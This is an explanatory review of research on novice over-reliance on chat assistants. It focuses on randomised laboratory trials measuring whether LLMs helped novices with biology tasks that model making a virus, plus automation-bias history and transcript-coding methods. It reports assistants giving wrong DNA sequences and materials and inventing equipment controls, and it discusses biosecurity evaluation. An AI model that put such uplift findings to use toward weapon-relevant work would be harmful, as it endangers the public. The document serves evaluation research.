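# Over-reliance on Chat Assistants: When Novices Get Less Help on Complex Tasks Than It Seems

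## What counts as help, and how a novice can speed up without succeeding more often

People with little training in a field now routinely ask chat assistants for help with it. A chat assistant is a large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, that a person consults in conversation while doing the task themselves. The help is often real and sometimes large, but it can look larger than it is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025. Novices with chat assistants sent in their first materials request sooner than novices with only the internet, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

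Over-reliance, which means accepting or acting on an assistant's output when it is wrong, is one obvious explanation for a gap like this between speed and correctness. The novice may instead have asked a poor question, ignored a good answer, or understood the advice but made a mistake carrying it out by hand. Telling these explanations apart requires fixed definitions, partly because researchers use the same words for different things.

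### Novices, complex tasks and uplift

A novice is a person with little or no training in the task, whatever their general education. The novices in these studies are often well educated. Hong and colleagues admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in growing mammalian cells, cloning DNA or measuring it by a method called qPCR. Undergraduates made up 81% of participants, and half of all participants came from biological fields. Someone with that background may know what a cell culture is without ever having kept one alive, so the results may not apply to people who have never studied biology.

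A complex task has many dependent steps, and an early error may show only later. *Who's the Leader?* (Bo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used machine-learning debugging as a test task for roughly this reason. An ordinary programming bug tends to have one fix, after which the program runs or passes its tests, but faults in machine-learning code compound and interact. It is also usually unknown how well a model could do on a given data set, so a beginner can't tell from a mediocre score whether anything is still broken.

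Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have an assistant and similar people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word: the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute applies it to bad actors attempting harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the change from one model version to the next. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas the more neutral "treatment effect" can be negative. Even so, a study can find zero or negative uplift.

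Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group may use. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, researchers often allow that group basic internet access. But search engines now include AI-written answers in their results, so an "internet only" group may get AI help without asking for it. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers. When researchers don't block them, the measured uplift will tend to be too small.

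Another comparison uses model-alone performance, which is how well the assistant does when researchers give it the task directly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found large uplift on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with LLMs beat the internet-only group and, on several tests, trained experts. Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift*, an account of the same study, also raises the question of how those novices compared with the LLMs working alone. A novice can gain a great deal from an assistant and still get much less from it than it could provide, because elicitation (asking well and supplying the right information) is a skill. For bench work, model-alone performance covers at most the parts that can be done in writing, since a chat assistant cannot carry out the physical steps.

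Here, "accelerated implementation" describes starting a task and moving through its steps sooner, without a matching rise in correct final results. It is not an established technical term. The nearest wording in the literature is in *Who's the Leader?*, which suggests that less skilled users "struggle with using LLMs to *accelerate* their implementation". The novices in that paper failed to speed up, whereas the novices described here do speed up, but their correct results don't increase to match.

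### Right or wrong, followed or not

Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. There are four possible cases, since an output can be correct or incorrect and a user can accept or reject it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
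| **Assistant is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance (on oneself) |

Over-reliance is P(follow | wrong), the probability that a person follows advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is P(reject | right), the probability that they reject it when it is right. How often a person acts on bad advice depends on both their over-reliance and how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose one assistant is wrong 5% of the time and its user follows 90% of the wrong advice, while another is wrong 30% of the time and its more careful user follows 40%. The first user acts on bad advice in 4.5% of cases and the second in 12%. A better assistant can therefore reduce total harm even as its users become less critical. But if a complex task has twenty independent steps, each with a 4.5% chance of acting on bad advice, about 60% of attempts would contain at least one bad step.

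Neither rate means much without the other. A person who follows everything has an under-reliance of zero, and a person who rejects everything has an over-reliance of zero, and neither has judged anything. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, therefore use a ratio, which in the terms above is

P(follow | right) ÷ P(follow | wrong).

A value of 1 means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. Someone who follows 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice scores 1.33, which is only slightly better than chance.

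Researchers disagree about which cases belong in these rates. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten compared only the final decision with the advice. That method counts a person as over-reliant even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Another ten separated out the person's own judgement. Usually, people in these experiments answer first, see the advice, then answer again, and the researchers count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed. This better distinguishes reliance from a person's own mistakes, but it fits novices on complex tasks rather badly, because a person who has no idea how to start has no answer to record before seeing the assistant's plan.

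### A task in four stages

People can make better progress on a task while hardly succeeding more often. Suppose a task has four stages, and a person must pass each one to reach the next. The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from an experiment.

| Stage | Pass rate, unaided | Share who get past, unaided | Pass rate, with assistant | Share who get past, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
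| 1 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 36% | 0.8 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 21.6% | 0.8 | 51.2% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 6.5% | 0.15 | 7.7% |

Without help, 21.6% of people reach the last stage and 6.5% finish. With the assistant, 51.2% reach the last stage and 7.7% finish. Someone who only counted how many people reached the last stage would conclude that the assistant more than doubles progress, but the share who finish rises by only 1.2 percentage points.

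The assisted group does worse at the last stage because that stage exposes an error nobody noticed earlier. If half of the assisted people who reach it have such an error and all of them fail, while the rest pass at the usual 30%, the overall pass rate is 15%. Without the hidden errors, 15.4% of the assisted group would have finished, twice as many as with them. If the group's pass rate at the last stage fell below about 12.7%, it would finish less often than the unaided group, despite still appearing far ahead at stage three.

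The same table can arise even when the assistant gives no bad advice. An assistant may help less skilled people through early stages where they would otherwise have dropped out, and they may then fail the final stage because they lack a skill the assistant cannot supply. The pass rate at that stage falls because a different group of people is attempting it. This pattern alone therefore does not show over-reliance. Researchers would also have to examine what the assistant advised and what people did with the advice.

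Small trials are also poor at detecting differences in how many people finish. With 77 people in each group, about the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues, the invented rates imply that 17 unaided and 39 assisted people would reach the last stage, but only five unaided and six assisted people would finish. Distinguishing those completion rates, 6.5% and 7.7%, with conventional statistical reliability would take roughly 7,000 people in each group. A trial of ordinary size that finds "no more successes" on a hard task has usually ruled out little more than a very large effect.

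### Speed, results, later ability, and feeling helped

The assistant in the example clearly helped with something. Whether that counts as help depends on which of four things we mean by the word: people work faster, produce better results, can do more afterwards without the assistant, or feel helped.

Speed is easy to measure, but it can make an assistant look more helpful than it is. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warn against measures such as speed, which AI can improve without any gain in human skill, and against scores that rise because the writing is more fluent or longer. Speed still helps when attempts use few resources and failure is visible. If the assisted person in the four-stage example works twice as fast and so gets two independent tries, the chance of at least one success rises from 7.7% to 14.8%. This calculation doesn't hold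 if the person repeats the same hidden error or never learns that the first attempt failed.

The quality of the result is the strictest of the four, and for a complex task it usually has to mean the quality of the final result. Reaching the third of four stages has some value to someone who will keep going, but it may have none to someone who needed the finished product.

Whether a novice can do a task unaided afterwards is a separate question from whether they over-relied on the assistant, although people often confuse the two. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "over-reliance" for failures of judgement on particular occasions and "overdependence" for the longer pattern in which a person keeps substituting the assistant for their own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A person who receives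 only correct answers never over-relies, but may still lose a skill or never acquire it. This hardly matters for mental arithmetic, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues worry more about LLMs, which are less reliable and take over reading, writing and reasoning together.

The feeling of being helped may not track any of these. All eight participants in *Who's the Leader?* believed they had learned something from ChatGPT, but they mostly described small facts, such as the names of settings, and their confidence in their debugging skills did not improve. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people in some conditions gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. Researchers can measure this feeling by asking programmers how long each task would take them with and without AI, as METR did in *Measuring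 the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). In the four-stage example, most of the visible evidence arrives early and is encouraging, so people would very likely feel helped.

### From cockpit prompts to fluent prose

The idea of over-reliance is older than chat assistants and comes largely from aviation and industrial control. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the *misuse* of automation, or over-reliance, from its *disuse*, the neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which lead people to ignore the machine. They used *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people still doing it.

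Psychologists called this problem automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person does the wrong thing because the aid recommended it.

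*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment. Eighty students did a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half of the students had a computer that announced events and recommended actions, and the researchers told them that it could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The computer failed to announce six events. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18, according to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the experiment. On six other events the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

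People remember those figures, but over all 100 events the students with the computer scored higher than the unaided students, 88.67 against 83.68. They gained about 11 points on the 88 events that the computer handled correctly, and lost about 2 where it failed to prompt them and 4 where it prompted them wrongly. The aid was therefore worth having even though it caused new errors. The published abstract says that the unaided students outperformed the others, which is true only of the events where the computer failed.

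The students guessed that about 82% of the computer's recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. This is a good reason to treat over-reliance as a behaviour, separate from trust. In a follow-up that Skitka describes, adding the word "Verify" to every prompt, adding a second crew member and telling people they must check all made no difference. Teaching people about omission and commission errors did reduce the number of wrong prompts they followed, from 3.84 out of six with the normal training to 2.59. Expertise does not always prevent over-reliance either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a simulator study in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone would not justify doing so.

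Over-reliance was less harmful and easier to avoid in the flight task than it is for a novice with a chat assistant. Each event was independent, so a wrong response meant losing one point and did not affect later events. The screen that showed the bad advice also showed a reliable gauge, whereas a novice designing a laboratory procedure either has no such gauge or cannot read it.

Cockpit aids gave short prompts about a narrow set of events, whereas a chat assistant writes confident paragraphs on any subject. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it states fabrications as fluently as facts, and that its range encourages the illusion that it is competent at everything. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. Effort may be part of the reason. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues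 that a coherent recommendation makes readers less likely to work out an alternative.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points overall. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice was not measurably different when the advice was wrong, even though explanations give reasons that people can check. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. When advice is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their score, even if their judgement does not improve.

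A novice can ask a chat assistant to explain its advice, which isn't possible with a warning light. But the novice has to know which sentence to ask about, and LLM output is often partly right. The two-by-two table fits such output poorly because it assumes one piece of advice and one decision. Someone who follows a twenty-step procedure with one bad step has relied appropriately nineteen times and over-relied once, and the experiment may still fail.

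## Laboratory trials: novices doing biology experiments with and without chat assistants

Somebody has to do a novice's experiment to find out whether it survives the bad steps in an assistant's advice, because a written test can't measure that. This takes a laboratory, weeks of supervision and a fair amount of money, and few researchers have tried. Hong and colleagues published the results of their trial in February 2026, and it was the largest public trial of this kind at the time. They ran it at Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology.

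### Eight weeks without a teacher

The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups: 76 could use the ordinary internet, and 77 could also use the leading assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They had five tasks, which were handling very small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The three middle tasks model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence, so the result matters to people who worry about biological weapons. The researchers registered the main question in advance, which was how many people in each group would complete all three of those tasks.

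Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and their only training was in safety. The list of materials they could request included irrelevant ones. They had to find a plan, choose the materials, carry out the steps by hand and judge whether the steps had worked, often over several days. They could make as many attempts as they liked. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the study's devices blocked email and messaging, so they could not ask friends with biology training for help.

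The trial gave the assistants a reasonable chance to help. All participants took a four-hour course in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to groups. The models also ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals are a less likely explanation for a poor result.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the people scoring their work did not. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two coordinators who did no scoring collected the samples and mixed the two groups' together. The statisticians wrote their analysis code before they learned who had been in which group. The main analysis included everyone the researchers had randomised, so the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures. Otherwise, a group could look better just because its weakest members had left.

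### Who finished

Four of the 77 people with assistants completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, meaning they tested only for an advantage to the assistant group. The P value was 0.759, so if assistants made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. This test can't show that assistants did harm, and a difference of one person is no reason to think they did.

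Results on the individual tasks looked somewhat more favorable to the assistants. The milestones in the table are intermediate targets the researchers set for each of the later tasks.

| Task | Completed, internet only | Completed, with assistants | Reached milestone, internet only | Reached milestone, with assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.3% |
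| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

The researchers had expected nearly the reverse. In their simulations before the trial, assistants had an advantage of 27 percentage points in cloning and 5 points in cell culture. In the trial itself, the assistant group did 13.6 points better in cell culture and 2.8 points worse in cloning. The expectation was reasonable, because much of the work in cloning is choosing and planning, which a person can do at a screen, whereas cell culture depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. The trial's main result can't be explained only by saying that a chat assistant can't teach manual skill. If that were the whole explanation, assistants should have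 helped least in cell culture.

### What nine successes can tell us

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, which is too few for a precise comparison. If two more people in the assistant group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% versus 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the assistant group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from assistants cutting the completion rate by three quarters to assistants multiplying it by more than two and a half.

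A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues had aimed for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the assistant group would finish. They later estimated that, because so few people in the internet group finished, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3.

Odds are successes divided by failures. In the internet group, 5 people finished and 71 did not, so doubling the odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. If assistants had really had that effect, a trial like this would have missed it almost two times in three. Given five successes in the internet group, the assistant group would have needed 13 to pass the statistical test. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times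 as many as this one had.

The trial provides better evidence about large effects. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the assistant group. This excludes both the gain of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. It seems safe to say that the models of mid-2025 did not enable novices to complete the tasks most of the time, but the trial does not show that assistants made no difference.

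Active Site attributes the low completion rate partly to the need to succeed at all three tasks, because the chances multiply. This is generally right, but the successes were far from independent. Multiplying the three rates in the table would give completion rates of about 1% for the internet group and 2% for the assistant group, and the true rates were several times higher. This is partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and probably also because the same able people tended to succeed at everything. The assistant group had slightly more successes on the two hardest core tasks combined (26 against 23), yet fewer of its members completed all three tasks. With numbers this small, the main result depends a good deal on which people happened to succeed at which tasks.

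### The case for a modest benefit

Cell culture gives the best evidence that assistants helped novices finish a task. The assistant group did better by 68.8% to 55.3%, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the assistant group did better by 79.7% to 62.5%, with a P value of 0.025. This comparison is a little less trustworthy because it excludes people who left, and having an assistant could affect who leaves. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, because they considered each task to reflect a different skill. If assistants had no effect on any of the four tasks and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be about 19%.

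The timing also favored the assistant group, though. Half of the assistant group had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, and half of the internet group by about day 45. The typical successful participant needed three attempts with assistants and four without. Hong and colleagues also report that the assistant group succeeded about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02). This average counts people who never succeeded as if they had taken the full eight weeks, so a group in which more people succeed will look faster even if its successful members took just as long. For cell culture, speed and success rate probably both improved. This was a real but ordinary gain, and the term "accelerated implementation" doesn't apply to it.

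Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. It treats the assistants' effects on different tasks as related, so results from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. It also accounts for some participants being generally more able than others. The estimated effect of assistants on a typical task of this kind is to multiply the success rate by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, is 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

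An effect of that size would raise a 10% success rate to 14%. That would matter to anyone running a large teaching laboratory, but a single novice would hardly notice it. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. It is still probably the best one-number summary of the trial. A small benefit is more likely than none, and a benefit above about 2.6-fold is unlikely.

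### Ahead at 21 steps out of 22

Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the right ones, and counted how many people in each group got past each step. The assistant group was ahead at 21 of the 22. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts the steps differently and gives 16 out of 17.)

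This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person has to pass one step to reach the next. If the steps were separate coin tosses, a score of 21 or better would come up about five times in a million, but here an early lead can carry through to later steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 assisted people and 60 of 100 unaided people start a task, and that half of each group drops out at every later step. The assisted group will be ahead by 80 to 60, then 40 to 30, then 20 to 15, and so on, even though the assistant helped only with getting started. The 22 steps are closer to four results, one for each task, and the same people produced all four.

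The researchers' own analysis accounts for this order within each task. For each task, it estimates how much more likely novices with assistants were to reach a later step than novices without them. The probability that assistants gave any advantage ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is decent evidence that novices with assistants got further, but it is much weaker than the "21 out of 22" figure makes it seem.

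The results for individual steps can differ from the final results purely because the same relative improvement is harder to detect when success rates are low. A trial of this size would detect a 1.4-fold improvement on a 50% success rate, a gain of 20 points, about four times in five. It would detect the same 1.4-fold improvement on a 6.6% success rate, a gain of less than 3 points, perhaps one time in seven. Active Site gives this as the reason its finer measures showed differences that the main measure did not. This explanation fits the early steps and cell culture, but it fits less well for completing the other three later tasks, where success rates were between 7% and 18%.

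An assistant may also help people with the early steps of a task but not the later ones, so progress on the steps doesn't carry through to the final result. In cloning, 22 people with assistants and 18 without produced at least one nearly correct piece of DNA. Success required two flawless pieces, which 12 people with assistants and 14 without produced. Of those who had produced a nearly correct piece, 55% with assistants went on to succeed, compared with 78% without. This pattern matches the four-stage example, in which an early lead disappears at the stage where the work has to be correct. But with only 40 people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

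The results depend heavily on where researchers set the steps. In virus production, more people in the assistant group finished the task (14) than reached its milestone (10), which should be impossible if people have to reach the milestone before they can finish. But the two used different measurements, and after the trial, before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the final threshold to what their own staff could achieve. This was not improper, but it means that reaching a milestone is a weaker sign of how close someone is to success than the word implies.

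The clearest example of novices working faster but no more accurately comes from the cloning task, where those with assistants requested materials earlier but were no more likely to request the right ones. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the assistants frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A novice who would otherwise have read for days before requesting anything could now quickly request the wrong materials. Even the count of correct requests may be too high, since Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many requests counted as correct also included wrong items.

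### How people used the assistants, and what they thought of them

People in the assistant group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the assistants more than any single website. Over the whole study, the text each person generated with the assistants ranged from almost none to about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about cells or equipment you don't recognize.

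Heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues read this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more assistance brings better results, but the evidence is weak. They estimate that each standard deviation of additional use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which includes both no effect and a very large one. People also chose how much to ask, and someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask than someone whose cells are thriving, which could hide a real benefit. The only characteristic that predicted success at cell culture was the score on a nonverbal reasoning test; previous biology experience did not, within the narrow range that the trial allowed.

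Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey sterile technique and what healthy cells look like better than text does, which is plausible. The comparison is slightly unfair to the assistants, though, because people who valued them could split their votes among products from three companies. The ranking also fits poorly with the cell culture result, where the group with YouTube and assistants did better than the group with YouTube alone.

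Between week 2 and week 8, participants with assistants became less convinced that the assistants helped, while participants without them became more convinced that they would have. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so Hong and colleagues attribute the disappointment to the assistants rather than the difficulty of the work. The disappointment may also have been a good sign, because people who lower their opinion of an assistant after weeks of seeing its advice fail are learning something about when to rely on it, even if they learn it too late to finish their work.

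### Ten people at Los Alamos

A much smaller study reported more encouraging numbers. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory to get bacteria to make a particular protein. The task took about three days, and each day's work depended on the day before. Five people could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

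Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, which three of five people passed with ChatGPT and one of four passed without it. After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT had finished. The paper is inconsistent about the other group. It reports one additional success, which would make two, but gives the total as three out of five.

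If ChatGPT made no difference, a result of three to one or better in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. Even if four people with ChatGPT had finished and only one without, the result would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. An expert also offered help to anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting another prompt. This was sensible in a pilot meant to find out where people get stuck, but it makes the completion rates hard to interpret.

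The kinds of error are more informative than the error rates. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, and it kept inventing equipment controls. It told people to press a red button on devices without one so often that the team named this the "red-button" problem. A novice will catch this error in seconds, because the button isn't there. The wrong materials in the Active Site trial were far more dangerous, because a wrong item looks just as real on the shelf as the right one. The invented buttons seemed to disappear with o1, the model in the final study, but participants then complained that reading its long, detailed answers slowed their work.

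Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should stop using statistical significance. They argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense here because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would prefer a detailed description of what people asked, in what form, and how they did at each of several well-defined points. They also want tasks divided into segments that each person attempts even after failing the previous one.

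The proposal for segments is good because it addresses a problem in the four-stage example, where the assistant helps weaker people reach the last stage and so makes the pass rate there look worse. If everyone attempts every segment, the groups remain comparable. But starting fresh at each segment also removes the errors that people carry forward from earlier ones, which are a large part of what makes a task complex. Ideally, a study would have some people work straight through and others start each segment with correct materials.

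The argument against significance tests is less convincing. Trials use large random groups because people differ. Testing ten people can show that a kind of error exists, as it did with the red button, but not how common the error is or whether it explains why people fail. Los Alamos and Active Site tested different models on tasks of different difficulty, so their results don't contradict each other. But anyone who had seen only the pilot's results, three out of five against one out of five, would probably have expected a much bigger effect than the larger trial found.

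### The British results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, has run its own laboratory studies but published only a summary. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an LLM, and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The report doesn't include the number of participants, completion rates or a comparison with people who lacked a model, but says that AISI hopes to release more later. The finding that novices can succeed with an LLM is compatible with the Active Site trial, in which novices could also succeed without one.

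The Active Site trial and AISI's studies do appear to disagree about heavier use. The difference may be real, since AISI may have used other models, given other training or set tasks that left more room for troubleshooting. But success can also lead to heavier use as easily as the reverse, because a person whose experiment is still going has more occasions to ask questions than one who gave up on the second day. Struggling people may have asked more in the Active Site trial, and persistent people may have asked more in AISI's studies. Telling these explanations apart would require assigning people at random to ask more or less, which neither organisation did.

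AISI gives firmer numbers for written work. People without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for instance, 54% of the model group would have. That would still be a far larger effect than any in the Active Site laboratory. AISI tested some protocols in a real laboratory to check its scoring, but experienced scientists can carry out a protocol that the person who wrote it could not.

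AISI's tests of the models alone show an even wider gap. By late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts with PhDs on written questions about troubleshooting experiments, and they had begun to beat experts on questions that included photographs. In the same tests, models could find the DNA sequences needed for a design but struggled to assemble a complete design correctly. This fits the Active Site results fairly well, because cloning, where the novices with assistants fell behind at the end, depends on getting that kind of design right.

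### What a trial can settle, and for how long

All of these results concern models from 2025. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The 2026 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend fixing the model version throughout a study, so that everyone knows what the treatment was.

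Adding the new models was still defensible, because the random split keeps the comparison between the groups fair and a real novice would also have switched to a better model when one came out. But the results can't be credited to any particular model. The newer models were also available for a larger share of the time spent on the later tasks, which makes the tasks a little harder to compare.

Those guidelines derive 33 recommendations from five principles: that a study measure what it claims to measure, that only the assistant cause the difference, that researchers say to whom the result applies, that the statistics support the conclusion, and that others can check the work. The Active Site trial does well on most of them. The researchers kept the two groups in separate rooms and blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four of that group's 76 members admitted to occasionally using AI for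 help with the study, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The trial's weakness is in its statistics. Under the guidelines, a novel causal claim needs a P value below 0.005, and not even the cell culture result comes close. Testing the trial's main question at that threshold, with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, would take roughly 760 people in each group.

Los Alamos would drop the significance test, while the guidelines would make it ten times stricter. The guidelines also recommend reporting the size of an effect with its uncertainty, instead of just whether the effect is significant. This seems the most useful advice for a field where a laboratory trial with 1,500 novices is unlikely soon. The Active Site estimate of 1.4, with its wide interval, is more informative than the P value of 0.759.

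One of the five lessons Righetti's post draws from the trial is that careful trials don't fit commercial schedules, since a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the model for anyone to download.

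He also argues that the main obstacle is skilled staff. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than his figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known written test of biology skills, but it took four people more than a year. Another lesson is that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards take months to build. This is prudent, but it also implies that a trial's results will usually arrive after people have been using the model for some time.

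Righetti has called for researchers to start designing trials with experts. Some writers on biosecurity go further and think novices are the wrong people to test. They argue that experts will benefit from a new model first, because they know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. On this view, by the time a trial detects a large effect on novices, trained people will have had the same help for years. Past attackers were also not all amateurs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. Others reply that novices vastly outnumber experts, so even a small improvement in each novice's chances could matter.

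The objection is strong as an argument about early warning, but novice trials are still informative about over-reliance. An assistant's errors matter most for the people least able to recognise a wrong answer, and a trial with experts would mostly leave them out. Expert trials are also harder to run, because recent graduates and professors both count as "experts", so a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. One solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with the assistant and one without, and compare the two results.

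Nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. Some features of the Active Site trial made the work easier than it would be for a novice working alone. The laboratory was fully equipped, nobody had to obtain materials from a supplier, and the researchers had simplified some of the work and divided it into separate tasks. Other features made it harder. Participants had only eight weeks, could not ask other people for advice, and could use the assistants only during sessions.

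Righetti thinks underestimation deserves particular attention because a trial measures both what the model can do and how much of that ability participants can draw out. People may take months to learn to use a model well. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues described a split between those who took the result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier and those who blamed the models of the time, and said they expected future trials with newer models to find larger effects. Completion rates can't show which view is right, because a novice who received bad advice and a novice who failed to carry out good advice both count as failures.

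## Transcript analysis: what assistants said and what novices did with it

Conversations between novices and assistants can help researchers tell whether a novice got bad advice or carried out good advice badly. Transcript analysis means systematically coding these messages, usually alongside some record of what the novice did next. It is slow and involves more judgement than readers might assume from the resulting percentages.

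### How researchers code a conversation

Researchers start by collecting the messages and a record of what the person did, such as a lab notebook, a log of edits or a submitted answer. The messages show what the assistant advised, but not what the person did with that advice.

They then divide the record into episodes, ideally short enough to contain one piece of advice and one decision. An episode might be one student's conversation about one quiz question, or all the consecutive messages about one programming concept. An episode that covers a whole afternoon will probably contain both right and wrong advice, so a single label can't describe it, but a very short one may end before the person comes back and changes their mind.

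For each episode, coders decide whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Some also record whether the advice answered the question, since correct advice can still be useless. Coders grading the advice should preferably not know how the task turned out, because advice tends to look worse after an experiment has failed.

At least two people should code the same sample separately, so that the researchers can check how often they agree. The raw agreement rate can mislead when one label is very common. Suppose two coders each label 80% of episodes as "followed", entirely at random. They will still agree on 68% of episodes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

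kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

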